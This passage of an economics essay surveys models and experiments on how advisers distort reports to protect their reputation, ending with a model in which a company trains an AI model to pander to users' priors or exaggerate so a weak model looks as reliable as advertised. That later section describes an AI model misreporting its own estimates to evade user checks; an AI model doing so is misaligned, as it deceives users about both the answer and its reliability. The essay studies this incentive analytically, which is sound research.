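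The chooser may also learn the truth only if she follows the advice. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an adviser who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. If the client takes the risk, everybody sees whether it worked. If she plays safe, nobody learns anything and his reputation stays where it was. He recommends the risk only if he thinks that its chance of success is at least

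L / (G + L),

where *G* is what his reputation would gain from a success and *L* is what it would lose from a failure. If he stands to gain 2 and lose 3, he needs a 60 percent chance of success. An adviser with a high reputation may have less to gain and more to lose. If the figures for him are 1 and 4, he needs 80 percent. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that whenever failures become relatively more damaging in this way, more respected advisers are more cautious. They point out that the pattern can reverse if the condition doesn't hold. The caution is also toward the safe option, which isn't necessarily what the client expected to hear.

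### When reputation produces exaggeration

An adviser who knows his own ability also has an incentive to move his reports away from the prior. Able advisers have better information, so their opinions move further from the prior, and an adviser can try to look able by expressing strong opinions.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the surveyor's report depends on what the homeowner thinks it represents. If she thinks he is reporting the inspection's figure, he still shades it toward the prior, although in some of their examples abler advisers do so less. If she thinks he is giving his best overall estimate, he exaggerates how far it is from the prior. In the previous section, the surveyor with crude instruments had an honest estimate of £2,600, while a better surveyor with the same reading would have said £3,500. A homeowner who hears a figure far from the prior of £2,000 will infer that the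 surveyor trusts his instruments, so the one with crude instruments is tempted to report more than £2,600.

Advisers who know their own ability can also give useful advice in cases where they otherwise couldn't. In the two-state example with a prior of 80 percent, surveyors who didn't know their ability could tell the homeowner nothing. They can when each knows whether his ability is 0 or 0.8. If only able surveyors said "groundwater", that answer would prove ability, so the others would want to give it too. In the most informative equilibrium, the able surveyor reports his test honestly, and the one whose test is worthless says "groundwater" about 19 percent of the time, even though he believes there is an 80 percent chance that the cause is a pipe. An adviser who knows he is uninformed may therefore sometimes contradict the prior to look able.

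Advisers who have an incentive to exaggerate don't necessarily exaggerate. The messages they choose are still coarse, and in several of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, abler advisers more often end up understating their views because they have to use the same words as less able ones.

Exaggeration persists in Prendergast and Stole's *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), where a manager makes the decision himself and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he overreacts to his own information, because a bold decision suggests that he knows something. Later he becomes too reluctant to change course, because a reversal would suggest that his earlier information was poor. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the manager's payoff depends directly on the decision as well as on his reputation, so his choices reveal everything he knows. An adviser whose statements don't directly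 affect his payoff can't reveal everything he knows. The observers in Prendergast and Stole's model also never see how the decision turned out, so a bold manager doesn't have to worry about being proved wrong.

In *Anti-Herding and Strategic Consultation*, Levy (2004) also studies decision makers who want to seem able. They contradict the prior and other people's recommendations too often, because following either would suggest that they had nothing to add. Some even avoid free advice, since a correct decision looks more impressive if nobody helped. Hörner and Onuchic find that the quack may similarly lean away from the prior in a version of their model with a single adviser.

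The direction of the distortion therefore depends on what the chooser takes as a sign of ability. If she mainly rewards being right, a weakly informed adviser shifts his report toward the prior. If she can't check and treats boldness as a sign of private knowledge, he may shift it away from the prior. But a lack of checking alone doesn't produce boldness. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the ordinary source conforms when nobody checks because it is competing with a perfect source whose reports are usually unsurprising.

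### A laboratory test

These theories are hard to test on real advisers because researchers rarely know what private information an adviser had. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, solved this problem in an experiment with 94 participants, using urns of two-layered balls. Each ball had a blue or orange core, which was the truth, inside a blue or orange shell, which was the adviser's signal. In one urn every shell matched its core, and in the other the shell's colour revealed nothing about the core. Each ball was equally likely to come from either urn, and neither player knew which.

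The adviser reported a shell colour, having decided before seeing the shell whether to report an orange one truthfully or call it blue. The chooser then saw the report and the core, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The adviser earned more when this estimate was higher, and the chooser earned more when it was more accurate. Participants kept the same role for 64 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each.

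In some rounds six of the ten cores in each urn were blue, and in others eight were. Ability here is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so *E* is 0.5 and honest reporting is possible for priors up to 75 percent. After an orange shell, the chance of a blue core is 33 percent when the prior is 60 percent and 57 percent when the prior is 80 percent. The theory therefore allows honest reporting when the prior is 60 percent but not when it is 80 percent.

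In the later rounds, when participants had some experience, advisers chose the honest plan 49 percent of the time with the 60 percent prior and 37 percent with the 80 percent prior. The difference is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but much smaller than a complete switch from honesty to conformity. At the 80 percent prior, calling an orange shell blue raised the chooser's estimate by about 10 points out of 100 on average. At the 60 percent prior, honesty raised it by only 2.4 points.

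Advisers choosing at random would also produce a rate near 49 percent. However, most participants behaved consistently. About 41 percent misreported most of the time under both priors, and 30 percent were mostly honest under both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15 percent switched with the prior as the theory predicts. The rules allowed lies only from orange to blue, so the experiment could detect conformity but not exaggeration.

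The choosers had more trouble. They generally ranked the four combinations of report and core in the right order and understood that a false orange report was the strongest evidence of the uninformative urn. But they misjudged how advisers' behaviour changed with the prior. Meloso and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how honest each chooser thought the advisers were. The median estimate was 50 percent under the 60 percent prior, which was about right, but 65 percent under the 80 percent prior, when the true figure was 37 percent.

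This made choosers too harsh on blue reports that turned out to be wrong. Under the 80 percent prior, they put the chance that such an adviser had the informative urn at 30 percent, whereas a chooser who knew how often advisers misreported would have put it at 44 percent. The researchers' best explanation is that choosers treated accurate reports as honest and inaccurate ones as lies. With eight blue cores out of ten, a blue report is usually accurate whatever the adviser saw, so misreporting looked honest. The choosers' harshness reduced the gain from misreporting but didn't remove it.

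Meloso and colleagues also had 47 new participants advise a computer programmed to treat every report as honest. The share of honest plans rose to about 66 percent with the 60 percent prior and hardly changed with the 80 percent prior. Trust matters because a wrong blue report does less damage to an adviser's reputation when the chooser suspects misreporting, which makes lying safer. At the 60 percent prior, honesty is the better choice only if the chooser thinks advisers are honest more than 57 percent of the time. Another 48 participants faced computers that started with no assumption about advisers' honesty and estimated it from experience. They behaved no differently from advisers facing people. They misreported 46 percent of the time in their first 16 rounds with the 60 percent prior, so the computers' estimates of their honesty never rose high enough for honesty to benefit them much.

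## Choosing between an informed and an uninformed adviser

Hörner and Onuchic study the case in which the chooser gives the whole reward to one adviser, which Ottaviani and Sørensen's result on competing advisers doesn't cover. They find an equilibrium in which the informed adviser reports the truth and the uninformed adviser doesn't favor the answers the chooser is most likely to accept. This equilibrium depends on what the chooser does when she can't tell the two advisers apart.

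### The benchmark

In the benchmark model, the truth is a number ω between −1 and 1, and every number in that range is equally likely. One adviser knows it exactly and the other knows nothing about it. The advisers know which of them is informed, but the chooser doesn't, and she gives each an even chance. She also has a signal of her own,

s = ω + error,

where the error is at most ε in either direction and every error in that range is equally likely. The advisers answer simultaneously. She compares both answers with her signal, and must then pick one adviser.

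Suppose the homeowner with the damp cellar knows only that the repair will cost between £1,000 and £3,000, with every figure in between equally likely. On the model's scale, £1,000 is −1, £2,000 is 0 and £3,000 is 1. She has estimated the cost from what a friend paid for a similar repair, and her estimate may be wrong by up to £500 either way, so ε is 1/2. One surveyor knows the exact cost and the other is guessing.

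A quote is plausible if it is within £500 of her estimate. If she estimates £2,300, the bill must be between £1,800 and £2,800, so a quote of £2,900 must be wrong and must come from the quack. An honest informed surveyor always gives a plausible quote, and the quack sometimes does by luck. If the quotes are £2,000 and £2,700, both are plausible, and she can't tell the surveyors apart by which quote is closer to her estimate, because she is as likely to be wrong by £400 as by £300. Each surveyor is then equally likely to be the informed one, as long as the quack gives every quote as often as the informed surveyor does.

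Her signal can therefore only rule answers out. Hörner and Onuchic compare it to knowing a few elementary facts about a subject. Someone who knows that Roman numerals had no zero can expose a fake historian who mentions one, but not one who happens to avoid the mistake.

Some quotes are more likely than others to pass this check. A quote of £2,000 is plausible whenever her estimate is between £1,500 and £2,500, which happens half the time. A quote of £3,000 is plausible only if her estimate is at least £2,500, which happens a quarter of the time. Hörner and Onuchic call an answer more extreme if, before she has seen her signal, it is less likely to look plausible. In this example, extreme quotes are far from £2,000 in either direction, so £1,000 is as extreme as £3,000.

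Every bill is equally likely, so a quack who says £2,000 is as likely to be right as one who says £3,000, but less likely to get caught. Hörner and Onuchic still describe a quack as pandering if he gives moderate answers more often than the informed adviser does.

### Settling ties with a coin

Suppose the informed surveyor is honest and the homeowner tosses a coin whenever both quotes are plausible. The quack then gets the job in half the cases where his quote is plausible. That is 25 percent of the time if he says £2,000 and 12.5 percent if he says £3,000, so he will say £2,000.

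If the quack always quoted £2,000, she could catch him by hiring whoever gave a different quote, as with the quack who always says "a pipe". If he spread his quotes evenly to avoid this, and she went back to tossing a coin, he would again do better by quoting £2,000. So there is no equilibrium in which she tosses a coin and the quack's quotes look like an informed surveyor's.

### Favouring the more extreme answer

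The homeowner can remove the quack's reason to play safe by favouring the more extreme of two plausible quotes. To find out how strongly she must favour it, start with how often the quack wins overall. He can win only when both quotes are plausible, and since she can't tell who is who, she picks him in half of those cases. If he spreads his quotes evenly over the range, both quotes are plausible with probability ε − ε²/3, or about 41.7 percent. His chance of getting the job is therefore

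½(ε − ε²/3),

or about 20.8 percent.

For him to have no favourite, every quote must give him this same 20.8 percent chance. A quote of £3,000 is plausible 25 percent of the time and is always the more extreme of the two, so she has to pick it in 20.8 / 25, or about 83 percent, of ties. In general, she has to pick the most extreme answer in a fraction 1 − ε/3 of ties.

A quote of £2,750 also needs some help. It is implausible fairly often, and it loses most of its ties against quotes that are further out, so she has to favour it over quotes nearer the middle. The same reasoning applies to each quote further in, and her preference for the more extreme quote gradually shrinks to an even chance at £2,000. If *m* is the distance of the more extreme answer from the middle, and *m* is at least 1/2, the probability that she picks it when ε is 1/2 is

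1 − (1/6) e^(1−m) (sin(1 − m) + cos(1 − m)).

For the quotes of £2,000 and £2,700 above, *m* is 0.7, and she hires the surveyor who said £2,700 about 72 percent of the time. The table shows what the quack earns from different quotes under the two tie rules.

| Quack's quote | Chance that it is plausible | Chance of getting the job with a coin toss | Chance that she picks it when it is the more extreme of two plausible quotes | Chance of getting the job when she favours extreme quotes |
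|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 50% | 25% | never the more extreme | 20.8% |
| £2,500 | 43.8% | 21.9% | 63% | 20.8% |
| £2,750 | 35.9% | 18.0% | 74% | 20.8% |
| £3,000 | 25% | 12.5% | 83% | 20.8% |

The quack now can't do better than giving each quote as often as the informed surveyor does. This also keeps the homeowner willing to use her tie rule. If he gave moderate quotes more often, they would become evidence of a quack, and she would no longer think the two surveyors were equally likely to be the informed one.

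Other tie rules would also work. For example, Hörner and Onuchic construct one in which her choice depends on how extreme the more moderate answer is. In a tie, she is equally likely to be right whichever surveyor she hires, so she neither loses nor gains by following such a rule. If she instead favours the quote she finds more familiar, she will be right just as often until the quack notices and changes his quotes.

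### Why the informed adviser tells the truth

If she favours extreme quotes, the informed surveyor might seem to have a reason to exaggerate. For example, he might consider quoting £2,900 when the bill is £2,300.

Sometimes the quack's quote is implausible. The informed surveyor is then certain to get the job if he is honest, so lying can't improve his chances.

In the other cases, the quack's quote is plausible and an honest answer leads to a tie. The tie rule makes every quote equally good for a quack, so he wins as often with £2,900 as with £2,300. But some of his wins with £2,900 come when the homeowner's estimate is above £2,800. The informed surveyor knows that this can't happen when the bill is £2,300, since the homeowner's estimate is never off by more than £500. Without those wins, £2,900 does worse than £2,300. The same argument rules out a lie toward the middle, such as £2,000,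 because the surveyor would miss the wins that a quack gets with that quote when the homeowner's estimate is below £1,800.

The bonus for extreme answers therefore makes up for the risk of being implausible only for an adviser who doesn't know the truth. An adviser who knows it can avoid the risk by being honest. Hörner and Onuchic prove that honesty is his only best strategy under this tie rule. Both quotes can be implausible only if he has lied, and honesty would still be his best strategy even if the homeowner always hired him in that case.

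Honest answers far from the middle are especially likely to win the job. The informed surveyor gets it about 71 percent of the time when the bill is £2,000 and 96 percent of the time when it is £3,000. At £3,000, three quarters of the quack's quotes are implausible, and the tie rule favours the informed surveyor in the rest. If we don't know which surveyor is quoting, a quote of £3,000 has a 58 percent chance of winning the job, compared with 46 percent for £2,000.

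Challenging the prior isn't penalized on average in this equilibrium because, across all the signals the decision maker might have, an uninformed adviser does equally well with every answer and an informed adviser can't do better than to report the truth, however surprising it is. An answer that conflicts with the decision maker's own signal still loses immediately. She favours surprising answers only to break ties, so she never has to choose an answer she finds less credible. Under some changes to the model, such as making moderate truths more common than extreme ones, the uninformed adviser may pander again, although the informed adviser still tells the truth.

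### How well the chooser does

When ε is 1/2, the homeowner can rule out the quack's quote about 58 percent of the time, and she then knows who the informed surveyor is and what the repair will cost. In the other 42 percent of cases, she is left with two possible bills and picks the informed surveyor half the time. Overall, she hires the informed surveyor about 79 percent of the time. If she budgets for the amount quoted by the surveyor she hires, her budget will match the bill equally often. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no equilibrium gives her a better chance of hiring the informed surveyor or of budgeting the exact amount.

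Announcing in advance how she will choose wouldn't help her. She is right exactly when the quack loses, provided the informed surveyor is honest, so what one of them gains the other loses. In such a zero-sum game, a player who announces her strategy in advance does no better than one who plays her best strategy without announcing it. Whatever rule she announced, the quack could still guarantee himself his 20.8 percent by giving every quote as often as an informed surveyor would, because she would then have no way of telling them apart when both quotes were plausible.

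A longer procedure has the same problem. She could ask each surveyor whether he is informed, let them reply to each other and ask again, but the quack can make up a figure for the bill, claim to be informed, and behave throughout as an informed surveyor would if that figure were correct. This argument assumes that expertise consists of a single number. In practice, she could ask each surveyor how he measured the damp, and the quack might struggle to answer. Hörner and Onuchic suggest that letting advisers question each other might help in other settings, because an expert may know best what his rival doesn't know.

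Having the surveyors speak in turn can leave the homeowner worse off. In Hörner and Onuchic's sequential version, the second surveyor hears the first one's answer, so an uninformed surveyor who follows an honest, informed one learns the true bill before speaking. If the homeowner's estimate is never off by as much as £250 (ε below 1/4), every equilibrium with an honest informed surveyor is worse for her than the one in which they speak simultaneously.

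The optimality result also assumes that she must hire somebody and that she and the surveyors can't pay each other. If she could credibly promise to hire nobody in some circumstances, she could identify the quack every time, because both surveyors know who he is. For example, she could ask each surveyor to name the informed one, and hire nobody unless their answers matched. The quack wouldn't get the job by naming himself, so he would lose nothing by telling the truth.

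### Who learns the most

A homeowner who already knows more about her repair bill is better at telling the informed surveyor from the uninformed one, and she is more likely to learn the exact bill from their quotes. Hörner and Onuchic summarize this as "information begets information". If her initial estimate is off by at most £250, she becomes certain of the bill 77 percent of the time and hires the informed surveyor 89 percent of the time. If it may be off by £1,000, she becomes certain 33 percent of the time and hires the informed surveyor 67 percent of the time. Neither homeowner knew the exact bill beforehand, so the difference in how often they become certain of it arises from hearing the same two surveyors.

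The gap narrows if we instead measure the root-mean-square error in each homeowner's best guess. Hearing the quotes reduces that error from about £135 to about £47 for the better-informed homeowner, and from about £408 to about £258 for the other. The less-informed homeowner's error falls by more in absolute terms because even narrowing the bill to two possible amounts is a big improvement on a range that may be as wide as £2,000.

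Choosers are also more likely to learn surprising truths than ordinary ones. With ε at 1/2, the homeowner becomes certain of the bill 50 percent of the time when it is £2,000 and 75 percent of the time when it is £3,000, because fewer of the quack's quotes are plausible when the truth is near the end of the range. The relative difference is larger for people who know less. If her estimate may be off by £1,000, the chances are 25 percent for the £2,000 bill and 50 percent for the £3,000 bill.

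Hörner and Onuchic apply these results to news audiences. People with little background knowledge should identify the true story less often, but surprising stories should make up a larger share of the ones they get right. This prediction doesn't follow from explanations based on partisan media, so it could be used to test the theory. Hörner and Onuchic also cite a survey by Angelucci and Prat (2024), in which people tried to tell true news stories from false ones. People did better when the true story suited their politics, but differences in socioeconomic background mattered up to about ten times as much. This fits the idea that background knowledge is what separates audiences, although socioeconomic background is only a rough measure of knowledge.

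### Less informative equilibria

The game also has other equilibria, including a babbling equilibrium in which the homeowner learns nothing and picks the right surveyor half the time.

In another equilibrium that Hörner and Onuchic describe, the informed surveyor says only whether the bill is above or below £2,000, and the quack guesses. If they disagree, the client hires the one who agrees with her estimate, and if they agree, she tosses a coin. When ε is 1/2, she would hire the informed surveyor about 69 percent of the time. Agreement with her estimate is a useful clue because the estimate is on the correct side of £2,000 about 88 percent of the time.

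### How people choose between advisers

Hiring whoever agrees with you is a much worse strategy if your own beliefs are unreliable. *'Identify the Expert'* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2023) tested this strategy with 600 people chosen to be representative of England and Wales by age and sex. Participants answered ten two-option economics questions, and after each answer saw what two computerized advisers recommended. One adviser, the Expert, always gave the answer that academic economists agreed on. The other, the Populist, gave the most popular answer from an earlier survey of 120 members of the public, which was right for only four of the ten questions. Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They then chose one to answer for them, and earned three times as much if they picked the Expert.

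The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 200. In the first group, which received no feedback on its answers, only 32.5 percent picked the Expert, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. Excluding ties, about 85 percent of this group chose the adviser who had agreed with them more often. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, an attentive chooser would quickly catch a quack who always gave the popular answer. Most of this group hired the Populist even though they had been told that he always gave the popular answer.

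Much of the problem was overconfidence. On the hardest question, participants were over 80 percent confident on average, but fewer than 30 percent of them were right. Alysandratos and colleagues calculated which adviser Bayes' rule would favour given each participant's stated confidence. It would have favoured the Expert for only 28.5 percent of this group, so participants would have done no better by reasoning perfectly from their beliefs. Hörner and Onuchic's chooser doesn't have this problem, because she knows how far off her signal can be.

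Alysandratos and colleagues told participants in the second group how many questions each had answered correctly. Since the Expert was always right, he must have agreed with each participant that many times. For example, if a participant answered five questions correctly and agreed with one adviser five times and the other seven times, the first was the Expert. Confidence no longer mattered, because participants could identify the Expert by simple logic unless the two counts were equal. The share who chose the Expert rose to 42 percent, still below chance.

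The third group received the same information about a stranger's answers instead of their own, in case people were reluctant to admit that they had been wrong. In this group, 34 percent chose the Expert. Some had an impossible task because the stranger had agreed equally often with both advisers, and the researchers estimated that the figure would otherwise have been about 43 percent. People still treated agreement as a sign of expertise when the answers were somebody else's, so reluctance to admit mistakes doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

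Participants who knew more economics did much better. Between 80 and 100 percent of those with at least eight correct answers found the Expert, compared with usually between 10 and 50 percent of those with fewer than six. This advantage is even stronger than the one Hörner and Onuchic predict for better-informed choosers, since in their model nobody does worse than a coin toss. But the experiment can't show whether real advisers would learn to exploit people's preference for agreement, because its advisers followed fixed programs.

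### Congenial answers

The experiment also didn't test how people choose between equally credible answers. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) came closer. People answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change by giving a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might or might not be truthful then told them that the true figure was higher or lower than theirs. By their own estimate, the two messages were equally likely to be true, so neither gave them a reason to trust or distrust the source. They still thought the source was more likely to be truthful if its message suited their politics.

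This habit differs from favouring the expected answer, because a congenial message can also move someone further from the middle. It also differs from the tie rule that Hörner and Onuchic need, which depends only on how extreme an answer is, whereas Thaler's participants responded to which side it favoured. If choosers settle ties by picking the more congenial answer, advisers have a reason to find out what choosers want to hear. But the participants rated each source rather than choosing between two, so the study doesn't directly show that people would choose a source because they trust it more.

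*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2021) tested whether advisers take advantage of the habit. American social media users learned the true answer to a question, such as whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher rate of violent felonies than US citizens. They then chose to send another participant either the true answer or the false one. Thaler paid some of these senders more if the receiver rated their message as likely to be truthful, and paid the others the same whatever the rating.

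Senders who were paid to look truthful sent false messages 7.3 percentage points more often than those who were not, which implies a rise from about 21 to 29 percent. They were 7.1 points more likely to lie when the false answer suited the receiver's party than when the true one did, even when the receivers had the same prior. Senders without this incentive ignored the receiver's party. In a second experiment, which used figures that the receiver thought equally likely to be too high or too low, the difference was 14.5 points. Most senders were also willing to pay to learn the receiver's party before answering political questions, and they used the information to send more false messages.

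Thaler explains this with a model in which a sender values honesty at τ and a perfect rating at γ. A receiver who expects honesty, but likes one answer better than the other, gives the unwelcome answer a rating that is lower by λ/2, where λ is the strength of the bias. The sender can avoid this loss by sending the welcome answer instead. Honesty is therefore worthwhile only if

τ ≥ γλ/2.

If receivers followed Bayes' rule, λ would be zero and an honest equilibrium would always exist. There may be no honest equilibrium if the bias is strong enough or the reward for good ratings is large enough.

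Like the informed surveyor, Thaler's senders knew the truth, but their pay rose with their rating, which is closer to payment by belief than to payment by selection. In the main analysis, they also had no rival to give the true answer when they lied, though a separate treatment had pairs of senders compete to be rated the more truthful. Even though higher ratings paid more, about seven messages in ten were true, so many senders seem to have valued honesty for its own sake.

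The receivers didn't correct for this. They knew whether a sender's pay depended on their rating, but they rated both groups of senders as equally truthful.

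## When users check only the answers that surprise them

Thaler's senders lied because receivers gave better ratings to answers that suited their politics. Cheng and Reshidi show that a company may have a reason to make its assistant pander even if users don't reward agreement, as long as users check surprising answers more often than expected ones.

### A model that has to look as good as advertised

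Companies advertise what their models do best, such as the share of graduate-level mathematics questions they answer correctly. These scores are little help to someone with a question about tax or a damp cellar. The model may be as reliable on her topic as advertised, or less reliable. The company wants her to believe it is as reliable as advertised, because she will stop using the assistant if she becomes convinced that it is less reliable.

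Suppose the homeowner asks an assistant what her repair will cost. She expects £2,000, with a standard deviation of £1,000. The assistant starts from the same prior and receives a noisy signal. Cheng and Reshidi measure the signal's precision by the weight it deserves, from 0 to 1. In their numerical example, the advertised precision is 0.97, but the precision on the user's topic is 0.3. If the signal points to £4,000, an assistant as precise as advertised would estimate £3,940, while the honest estimate at a precision of 0.3 would be £2,600.

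The company commits in advance to a reporting policy, which turns the weak model's honest estimate into the answer the user sees. In practice, it would do this through training, since it can't consider each question as it arrives. The user knows the policy but not which kind of model she is facing, and she assumes that a model as good as advertised reports honestly. After seeing the answer, she may check it and learn the true bill. The company tries to maximize the average log odds she assigns to the model being as good as advertised.

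### How a weak model loses its reputation

Even if nobody checks the answers, their spread can reveal a weak model. A reliable model follows its signal, so its answers have a standard deviation of about £985. The weak model's honest estimates stay closer to the prior, with a standard deviation of only about £548.

Any check also damages the weak model's reputation, because its honest estimates of the bill have a root-mean-square error of about £837, compared with £173 for the reliable model. If the assistant answers £2,600 and the bill comes to £3,400, the homeowner will strongly suspect that she has the weak model. Distorting the estimate adds to the damage, because a distorted answer tends to be further from the true bill.

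As before, *T* and *r(T)* are the distances of the honest estimate and the reported answer from the prior. If α is the probability that the user checks an answer at a given distance, the company's loss is

D(Q ‖ P) + D₀ E[α(|r(T)|)] + (1 / 2v_H) E[α(|r(T)|)(r(T) − T)²],

where E is an average over questions. The first term is the relative entropy between *Q*, the distribution of the weak model's answers, and *P*, that of the reliable model's answers. It is zero only if the two match. The second term is the damage done by checks even without distortion, and the third is the extra damage from distortion. If v_L and v_H are the variances of the weak and reliable models' errors,

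D₀ = ½[v_L/v_H − 1 − ln(v_L/v_H)].

In the example, D₀ is about 9.6, so checking an honest answer lowers the log odds by that much on average, which is equivalent to dividing the odds by about 15,000.

### Honesty is never the best policy

The third term depends on the square of the distortion, so a very small distortion barely changes it, but can bring a noticeable gain by making the weak model's answers look more like the reliable model's. A reliable model puts the bill near £4,000 about 56 times as often as an honest weak model does, and near £5,000 about 18,000 times as often. This ratio grows with distance, while the average damage from checking an honest answer never exceeds D₀. Cheng and Reshidi use this to prove that no pattern of checking makes honest reporting the company's best policy.

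If the user checks every answer with the same probability *a*, the second term is the same whatever the policy. The company only has to weigh looking reliable against the cost of distortion. Its best policy multiplies every departure from the prior by a factor *k*, which solves

1/k − (β_L/β_H)k = [aβ_L/(1 − β_H)](k − 1),

where β_L is the precision on the user's topic and β_H is the advertised precision. The left side is the gain from stretching answers a little further, and the right side is the cost. At *k* = 1, which is honesty, the cost is zero and the gain is positive, so the company always exaggerates.

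| Share of answers that the user checks | Stretch factor | Answer when the honest estimate is £2,600 | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | £3,080 | £944 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | £2,710 | £843 |
| All | 1.06 | £2,640 | £837 |

### Why uneven checking produces pandering

Now suppose that the homeowner accepts answers close to what she expected. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the probability of a check is

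α(d) = 0.25(1 − e^(−10d²)),

where *d* is the answer's distance from her prior, here in thousands of pounds. She never checks an answer of exactly £2,000. She checks about 12 percent of answers that are £250 away and 23 percent of those that are £500 away, and the rate then levels off at 25 percent.

Answers near £2,000 are now safer for the company. It still wants to imitate a reliable model, but it multiplies the weight of each possible answer by e^(−D₀α). An answer that she has a 25 percent chance of checking counts for about an eleventh as much as one she never checks. After this discount, the distribution the company wants to imitate has about 2.4 times as many answers right at the prior as honest reporting would produce.

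The company therefore does best to pander whenever its honest estimate is between roughly £1,200 and £2,800, which covers about 85 percent of estimates. Outside that range, the homeowner is hardly more likely to check a more surprising answer, so the company exaggerates again. She checks any given answer at most a quarter of the time. If she checked every answer at that rate, the company would exaggerate throughout, so it panders because she checks the expected answers less often.

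Checking has to increase steeply enough with surprise for this to happen, but how steeply depends on what the company advertises. As advertised precision approaches 1, checks become so revealing that avoiding them matters more than anything else. In the limit, the company chooses the answer *y* that minimizes

α(|y|)[v_L + (y − t)²],

where *t* is the honest estimate's distance from the prior. Suppose the homeowner checks 14 percent of answers at £2,000, and one percentage point more for every £100 of surprise. For an honest estimate of £2,600, the company's best answer would be about £2,390. This lowers the chance of a check from 20 to about 18 percent, and the distortion is small compared with the model's usual error.

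### When the model knows almost nothing

Cheng and Reshidi find that as the adviser's precision on a topic falls to zero, pandering disappears and exaggeration takes over. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, however, a quack still panders by giving too many moderate answers if the chooser settles ties by tossing a coin.

The difference comes partly from the number of possible answers. When there are only two, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a weak source has to agree more to look like a perfect one. With a continuous range, a weak source's honest estimates are too close to the prior, so it has to disagree more. A model that knew almost nothing about repairs would honestly answer about £2,000 every time, and a user who knew this would soon recognize such a model.

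The two papers also measure pandering differently. Cheng and Reshidi compare an answer with the model's own estimate, while Hörner and Onuchic compare how often the quack and the informed adviser give moderate answers. The same model can therefore exaggerate by the first measure and pander by the second. For example, if the homeowner checks a quarter of all answers, Cheng and Reshidi's formulas imply that an almost ignorant model's answers should vary by about £330. That is far more than its honest estimates would vary, but only a third as much as a reliable model's answers, so she would hear figures fairly close to her own even though the model has almost no evidence for them.

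For a fixed advertised precision, pandering fades both when the model knows very little and when its precision approaches the advertised level. In the second case, the incentive to spread out its answers shrinks in proportion to the gap between actual and advertised precision, while D₀ shrinks with the square of that gap. Avoiding checks therefore stops mattering sooner than looking reliable does, and the small distortion that remains is exaggeration.

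So the effect of a larger gap between advertised and actual precision on pandering depends on what widened the gap. Pandering becomes more common if the company advertises a better model, but eventually becomes rarer if the model's actual precision on the topic falls. For any two topics, if the advertised precision is high enough and users check comparable departures equally often, the company shades its answers more, relative to how much the model's honest estimates vary, on the topic where the model is less precise.

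### Known policies and shared priors

Few users know how a company's training turns evidence into answers. Suppose the homeowner wrongly assumes that even a weak model reports honestly. If she checks a quarter of all answers, the same formulas give a stretch factor of about 1.41 instead of 1.19. If she checks only surprising answers, as in the example above, the company does best when the model replaces about 97 percent of its honest estimates with exactly £2,000. A user who knew the policy would not be fooled, because a reliable model rarely gives exactly the expected figure. Trusting users could face more pandering than Cheng and Reshidi's results suggest.

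The policy must also be deterministic, and a higher estimate must always produce a higher answer. Hörner and Onuchic's quack chooses his answers at random, and chatbots' answers usually contain some randomness. If nobody checked, random noise could disguise a weak model just as well as stretching does, because only the spread of its answers would matter. If users checked all answers equally often, noise would work less well than stretching, because it moves answers away from the truth regardless of the evidence.

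The model also starts from the user's prior, so in the example the weak model's honest estimate rises by 70 pence for every extra pound she expects. Real assistants seem to give users' beliefs less weight. On Botas and colleagues' scale, where 100 means fully following the user's confidence, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16 in conversation and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7. These scores aren't directly comparable with estimates of a repair bill, but they suggest that many assistants don't start from the user's view.

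### Do users check this way?

Cheng and Reshidi take the user's checking as given, but checking surprises more isn't obviously sensible. Suppose the homeowner thinks the assistant always reports honestly and has an even chance of being as good as advertised. A surprising answer of £4,000 is strong evidence that it is as good as advertised, so it leaves her with an uncertainty of only about £200 about the bill. The £2,000 answer she expected leaves an uncertainty of about £680. If she only wants an accurate figure, she therefore gains more from checking the expected answer. Checking surprises makes sense if mistakes do her more harm when an answer changes her plans, for example because other people will blame her only for departing from the status quo.

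Some people say they check only the answers that surprise them. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 38 percent of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, and 51 percent said they do so selectively. Some of the selective checkers looked only at answers that seemed wrong or strange, while others checked when accuracy was important, such as for a university essay. In the survey *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), respondents on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only information that seems obviously false.

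Experiments on behaviour also give mixed results. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 people to choose a diagnosis for a described patient, then played them an AI recommendation that the researchers had arranged to agree or disagree. Participants took longer to decide after disagreement, which may reflect closer scrutiny or the time needed to consider changing their answer. They changed it 45.7 percent of the time after disagreement and 1.2 percent after agreement. Agreement also made them more confident, although the researchers had arranged it regardless of the symptoms. By contrast, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that checking depended mainly on the user's characteristics. For instance, people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to consult other sources. This is closer to each user checking at a constant rate, which would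 produce exaggeration.

The format of an answer may also affect whether users check it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations and found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude had produced something such as code or a document, though they may have tested that output outside the conversation.

Users also rarely check answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants clicked on about 12 percent of ChatGPT's references and often agreed with answers without looking at the sources. If users checked 12 percent of all answers regardless of content, the best stretch factor in Cheng and Reshidi's example would be about 1.30.

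### Admitting ignorance

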